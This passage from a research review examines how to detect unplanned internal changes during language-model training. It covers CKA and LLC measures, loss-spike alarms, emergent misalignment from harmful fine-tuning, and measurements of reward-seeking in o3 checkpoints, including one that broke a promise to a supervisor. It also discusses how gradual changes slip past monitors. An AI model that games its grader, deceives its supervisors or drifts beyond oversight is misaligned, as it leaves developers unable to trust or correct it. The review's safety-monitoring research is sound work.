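- For small disturbances, the drop in CKA grows with the square of their size, according to *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026).

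The last result means that if a reorganisation proceeds evenly in one direction over 100 checkpoints, CKA drops only about 1/10,000 as much between neighbouring checkpoints as between the first and the last. A monitor should therefore also compare each checkpoint with much earlier ones.

No measure is best for every purpose. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on six tests with known answers, using language, image and graph networks. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. One test checked whether the measures could distinguish groups of models that had learned to rely to different degrees on a shortcut, an artificial clue in the training data that gave away the label. For BERT on film reviews, CKA scored 0.38 and the best measures only 0.64, where 1 is perfect. For one image classifier, CKA and several other measures scored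 1. The weak result for language is discouraging, because a monitor should catch a model starting to rely on a shortcut. However, the benchmark compares separately trained, finished models, and only in their last hidden layer.

### What a benchmark of planted changes would need

A benchmark for training monitors would need runs in which researchers cause a reorganisation on purpose. As in the test for learning-rate effects, they could train two copies from one checkpoint, but with only the data differing between them, so that one copy learns a new skill or no longer needs an old one.

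A model may change long after it has seen the relevant data, as happens in grokking. The researchers would therefore also need to measure the planted change directly, using something like Kakati's readability, and to keep the measurements from anyone who designs or adjusts the detectors.

The planted changes should vary in speed, size and the share of inputs affected. Some should leave the test scores unchanged. They should include losses of structure as well as gains, since a detector that looks for growing complexity may miss a loss. Each detector should also be tested on runs without a structural change, trained with several learning rates, schedules and data mixtures. Another useful control is to rotate or reorder a network's neurons and adjust the next layer to compensate, which leaves the network's function the same, so any alarm would be false.

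Studies of change detection suggest how to score the results. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025) counts any alarm at or after the true change as correct and reports the delay separately. A training benchmark should also set a deadline for detection, because otherwise an alarm on the final checkpoint would count as a success. It should report false alarms alongside delay, because reducing one can increase the other. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced changes at known points while groups of AI agents were learning, for instance by altering their reward. Making its detector more sensitive gave earlier detection but many more alarms before the change.

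A benchmark should also test whether people can explain the change behind an alarm, because an alarm is of little use if they misinterpret it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers often label by the words that activate them. A simple labelling test correctly rejected all 16 meaningless features. But removing a feature that had passed the test affected the model's predictions in a way that supported the label in only 45% of the cases that could be evaluated. In a benchmark of planted changes, participants could say what they think changed, and the organisers could compare their answers with the actual changes.

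The number of runs limits how low a false-alarm rate anyone can establish. If a detector raises no alarm in 13 uneventful runs, the true rate could be as high as about 21% per run at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a false alarm. Kakati's default runs took three to seven GPU-hours each, so 300 would take 900 to 2,100 GPU-hours. That is feasible for small encoders, but nobody could train a large language model 300 times to calibrate an alarm.

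## Have these methods caught a change that matters for safety?

No unsupervised method appears to have found a safety-relevant change in a language model before people knew to look for it. Laboratories don't publish everything they monitor, so an unreported case is possible. Developers run automatic alarms on large training runs, but those they describe publicly mostly detect problems with the training process itself.

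### What developers watch during training

The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes one such alarm in *K2-V2* (2025), a report on a 70-billion-parameter language model. The alarm detects loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. It goes off when the loss stays above one threshold for a whole window of steps, which rules out brief jumps, and exceeds a higher threshold at least once in that window, which rules out a loss that is high but steady. A sensitive version only notifies staff, while a stricter one also restarts the run from an earlier checkpoint. The team lets narrow spikes pass because the loss often recovers without intervention, but rolls the run back after wide ones because they sometimes lower the model's later test scores.

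*K2-Horizon* (2026), the team's report on six newer models with up to 375 billion parameters, gives the thresholds. A restart requires ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2. These thresholds suit only one range of losses. Partway through the largest model's pre-training, the team changed the data mixture, and the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10. With the same thresholds, a single step above 1.2 would probably have caused a restart soon after the switch, although nothing had gone wrong. The report calls this planned switch a "phase transition", meaning only that one phase of the training schedule ended and the next began.

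The K2-Horizon alarm uses only the training loss. The team also examined the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights, and found that it was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) examined an internal signal, a statistic from the layer that first processes the image. In the largest image model, this statistic spiked one to eight steps before 14 of 15 loss spikes, but it spiked 76 times in all, so about four in five of its warnings were false.

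Developers also monitor post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into a usable product. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on post-training DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a training design that includes a monitoring dashboard. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends watching the entropy of the model's predictions, the spread of its rewards, its divergence from the base model and the gradient norm, with a threshold for each set before the run. It says most failed runs cross a threshold 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks.

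Divergence from the base model comes closest to a search for unspecified changes, because it compares outputs without looking for a particular behaviour. According to the guide, a sudden rise often indicates instability or reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. However, the 30-to-100-step figure describes failed runs, and developers also need to know how often the same signals cross their thresholds in successful runs.

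Developers have already used general measurements to notice an unplanned change and act on it. Late in the K2-V2 run, the overall size of the weights almost stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 0.0000015. The team suspected that the model had stopped learning, so it held the rate at that level instead of lowering it to zero. The team also noticed, but did not explain, that the gradient norm peaked halfway through the run and then fell, whereas it normally rises towards the end. These observations concerned the efficiency and stability of training. A loss-spike alarm would not go off if a model adopted a new way of reaching its answers while its loss kept falling smoothly.

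### An abrupt turn during harmful fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is a more relevant test case. A model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 by testing the behaviour of models they had fine-tuned on insecure code, before anyone had studied the problem's onset in the weights.

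Turner, Soligo and colleagues then looked for that onset in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used the smallest possible LoRA adapter, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix. They could therefore follow everything the model learned by tracking those two vectors. According to the summary in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the adapter learned the direction for misalignment in a narrow window of training steps, and the transition was visible both in the weights and in how misalignment scaled.

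It is less clear when behaviour follows. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* predicts that behaviour changes after the gradient norm peaks, with a delay that grows with the logarithm of the model's capability. The paper derives this delay from theory and offers it for testing, so it is not a measured warning time.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the weight analysis on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At each step t, they measured the cosine of the angle between the adapter vector's movement from t to t + 5 and its movement from t back to t − 5. A straight path gives −1, a right-angle turn 0 and a complete reversal +1.

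A value near 0 doesn't necessarily mean that the vector has turned. Suppose it moves a distance d in a steady direction every five steps, plus independent random movement of size s. In a space with many dimensions, the cosine is then about

−d² / (d² + s²).

This value is −0.9 when the steady movement, d, is three times the random movement, s. If the steady movement slows until d is a third of s, the value becomes −0.1, even though the direction never changed. Rao and colleagues discarded the shortest movements to reduce noise, but a fixed cut-off can't separate a turn from a slowdown when the random movement is large.

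Rao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmful financial advice, then on good advice, then on harmful advice again. The rotation measure spiked at step 200 of the first stage but not in the later stages, even though the last one also used harmful data. They also report that the spike didn't match the rise in misaligned answers, but this comparison is less informative than it seems because the rotation curve came from the smallest adapter and the scores they cite came from a larger one. The missing spike in the later stages is better evidence that the signal is unreliable, though it may be missing because the model didn't need to learn the same direction again.

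One of their behavioural results was also misleading. After only 40 examples of good advice, the misalignment almost disappeared, and further harmful training didn't bring it back. This looked like a lasting reorganisation until they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they matched the lengths, harmful training could misalign the model again.

In all of this work, the researchers knew what they were looking for. They chose data they expected to cause misalignment, tracked an adapter trained only on that data, and had questions ready to measure the result. A developer who saw the same rotation during ordinary fine-tuning would know that the adapter had changed direction, but not whether the new direction was harmful. Measuring behaviours chosen in advance might also give an early warning. *Emergent Misalignment* scored a 7-billion-parameter model at every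 checkpoint and found that, with medical data, hallucination rose sharply before other misbehaviour appeared.

### Stages in a reinforcement learning agent

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the LLC also tracks stages when a network learns from rewards. The agent is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right on an 11-by-11 grid. It gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the reward shrinks with every step. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and at a random position in the others.

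The grid is small enough to calculate the agent's regret exactly. Regret is the difference between the best possible average return and the agent's own. Training usually went through three stages, and the LLC estimates, averaged over 25 runs, rose from each to the next:

| Stage | What the agent does | Average LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
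| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell sharply at each transition while the LLC rose, so anyone watching the return would also have seen these changes. Elliott and colleagues found one internal change that wasn't visible in the return. During stage 3, the LLC estimate declined in every run although the agent's behaviour and regret barely changed. They interpret this as a shift to a simpler representation of the same behaviour. But the decline was gradual, and they didn't identify what had changed inside the network. They suggest estimating the LLC of individual layers to detect structure that doesn't show in behaviour, but this hasn't yet been tried in this setting.

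Elliott and colleagues described each kind of behaviour mathematically, then assigned a checkpoint to a stage if its behaviour was close enough to the description. The stages therefore did not come from an unsupervised search. The LLC was consistent with the stages, but the researchers didn't use it to find them.

Stage 2 matters for safety because the agent has learned the wrong goal. Elliott and colleagues point out that it would count as misaligned if training stopped there and its designer wanted it to seek the cheese. Their theory suggests why such a stage can last. It applies the Bayesian trade-off between loss and LLC to regret, so a simpler policy with higher regret remains more probable as long as

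Δλ > (n / ln n) ΔG,

where Δλ is the difference in LLC, ΔG is the difference in regret and n is the number of episodes. The LLC estimates for stages 2 and 3 differ by about 203. With 10,000 episodes, the simpler policy would win if its regret were no more than 0.19 higher, and with a million episodes, no more than 0.003 higher. These numbers don't predict when ordinary training will switch.

If the cheese is in the corner in every training episode, the agent can get the best possible return by always going to the corner. An agent that learns to do this still goes there when the cheese is somewhere else. An LLC curve wouldn't reveal this on its own, because the LLC measures how complex a policy is, not which goal it achieves. Finding the problem requires an episode with the cheese outside the corner.

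### Reward-seeking in a production run

The same difficulty arises in language models. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary outputs don't show which kind a model is.

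Højmark and colleagues therefore built a test that separates them. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that ignores the grader should not become less honest when it learns that the grader rewards dishonesty.

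They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the work. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

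A larger experiment used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents gave conflicting style preferences to pairs of authorities drawn from a set of four: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The experiment used 36 fine-tuned models for each of four checkpoints. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often in every pair that included it, while the gaps in the other pairs changed comparatively little. Those other pairs serve as a control, because a general improvement in learning from documents should have affected them too.

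Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models with known preferences. It mostly identified the authority that each model had learned to please, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests preferred the grader more strongly than the original models did. These checks give good reason to trust the trend, but it comes from a single training run. A negative result in a new model would be hard to interpret, because the documents might have failed to change the model's beliefs.

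The shift looks more like a trend than a jump. It was almost steady on two of the four main tasks, and the evidence on the other two was mixed. But there were only four checkpoints, so an abrupt change could have happened between two of them. Averaging over 14 evaluations could also smooth out jumps that happened at different times.

A detector of abrupt change could easily miss a gradual shift of this kind. Suppose the share of answers that side with the grader rises steadily from 20% to 80% over 300 checkpoints, or 0.2 percentage points per checkpoint. Near the middle of the rise, it would take about 500,000 answers from each of two neighbouring checkpoints for the difference between them to reach two standard errors. Ten answers from each would usually be enough to distinguish the first checkpoint from the last.

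Comparing distant checkpoints solves the problem of small steps, but those checkpoints will also differ in many other ways. An unsupervised detector would report a large change without separating reward-seeking from better programming. Højmark and colleagues could separate them because they asked a precise question and included pairs of authorities that should not show the effect.

One proposal is to measure the preference for the grader during training, because a sudden rise might be an early sign that the grader rewards unintended behaviour. Nobody has validated the measurement for this purpose yet, and it would also be a behavioural metric that people had defined in advance.

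Measurements of a model's internal activity can reveal reward-seeking that its written reasoning omits. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic's reports on its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers showed that the model represented tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from other tasks, and that this difference grew during training. These are the closest published examples of a laboratory monitoring internal change for safety, but as Højmark and colleagues describe them, both concern a concept that researchers had already named.

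### From an alarm to a decision

If an unsupervised detector raises an alarm, investigators will need the checkpoints around it. The K2 Team saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps but later deletes most of them, usually keeping one per 5,000 steps. A change that took 1,000 steps could begin and end between two of the remaining checkpoints. Automatic rollbacks can also remove evidence. In the first part of the largest K2-Horizon model's run, 184 of 267 loss-spike episodes happened on branches that the team later abandoned. After an alarm about a structural change, developers should preserve the branch, including its training data and random seeds, before restarting training.

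Investigators can then check for ordinary causes. When the K2 Team changed its data mixture, it also reset the optimiser and raised the learning rate gradually from near zero, so a detector might have responded to any of the three. Training a separate copy with each change alone would separate their effects. Investigators should examine the data as well as the training settings, because the mismatch in answer lengths misled Rao and colleagues.

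If the change remains unexplained, the next step is to find where it happened. Researchers can score a fixed set of texts with the checkpoints on either side of the alarm to identify the examples whose predictions changed most. Measuring individual attention heads can narrow the search to a component, and a crosscoder can suggest which features appeared or disappeared. People still have to read the examples and propose an explanation.

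An intervention can test that explanation. Anthropic's researchers pushed Claude Fable 5's activations away from its representation of the grader, and Højmark and colleagues report that this changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the representation influences the model's behaviour. To connect a feature with a change during training, researchers could remove it from the later checkpoint to see whether the new behaviour disappears, and add it to the earlier one to see whether the behaviour appears. They would also need to compare the results with equally strong disturbances in random directions, since almost any large disturbance changes behaviour somehow.

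Alarms could also help developers decide when to run tests that need a lot of compute. Few developers could fine-tune 36 models for every checkpoint, but they might run such a test when a detector that needs less compute detects something unusual. They should also run it at fixed intervals, because the detector may miss gradual changes.

Whether to pause training depends on what the change might be and whether further training would make it harder to undo. Developers already accept some lost work. The deepest rollback of the largest K2-Horizon model discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens, just under 1% of its pre-training. Pausing to diagnose a change leaves expensive hardware idle, so a weak alarm may justify only saving the evidence and continuing. Developers can still postpone the model's release, or its access to sensitive systems, while they investigate. The case for pausing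 is stronger if an intervention links the change to deception or resistance to oversight.

Automatically restarting the run, as developers do after loss spikes, would be a poor response to such an alarm. If developers kept restarting from earlier checkpoints until the detector raised no alarm, they might select a run in which the same change happened too slowly to detect.
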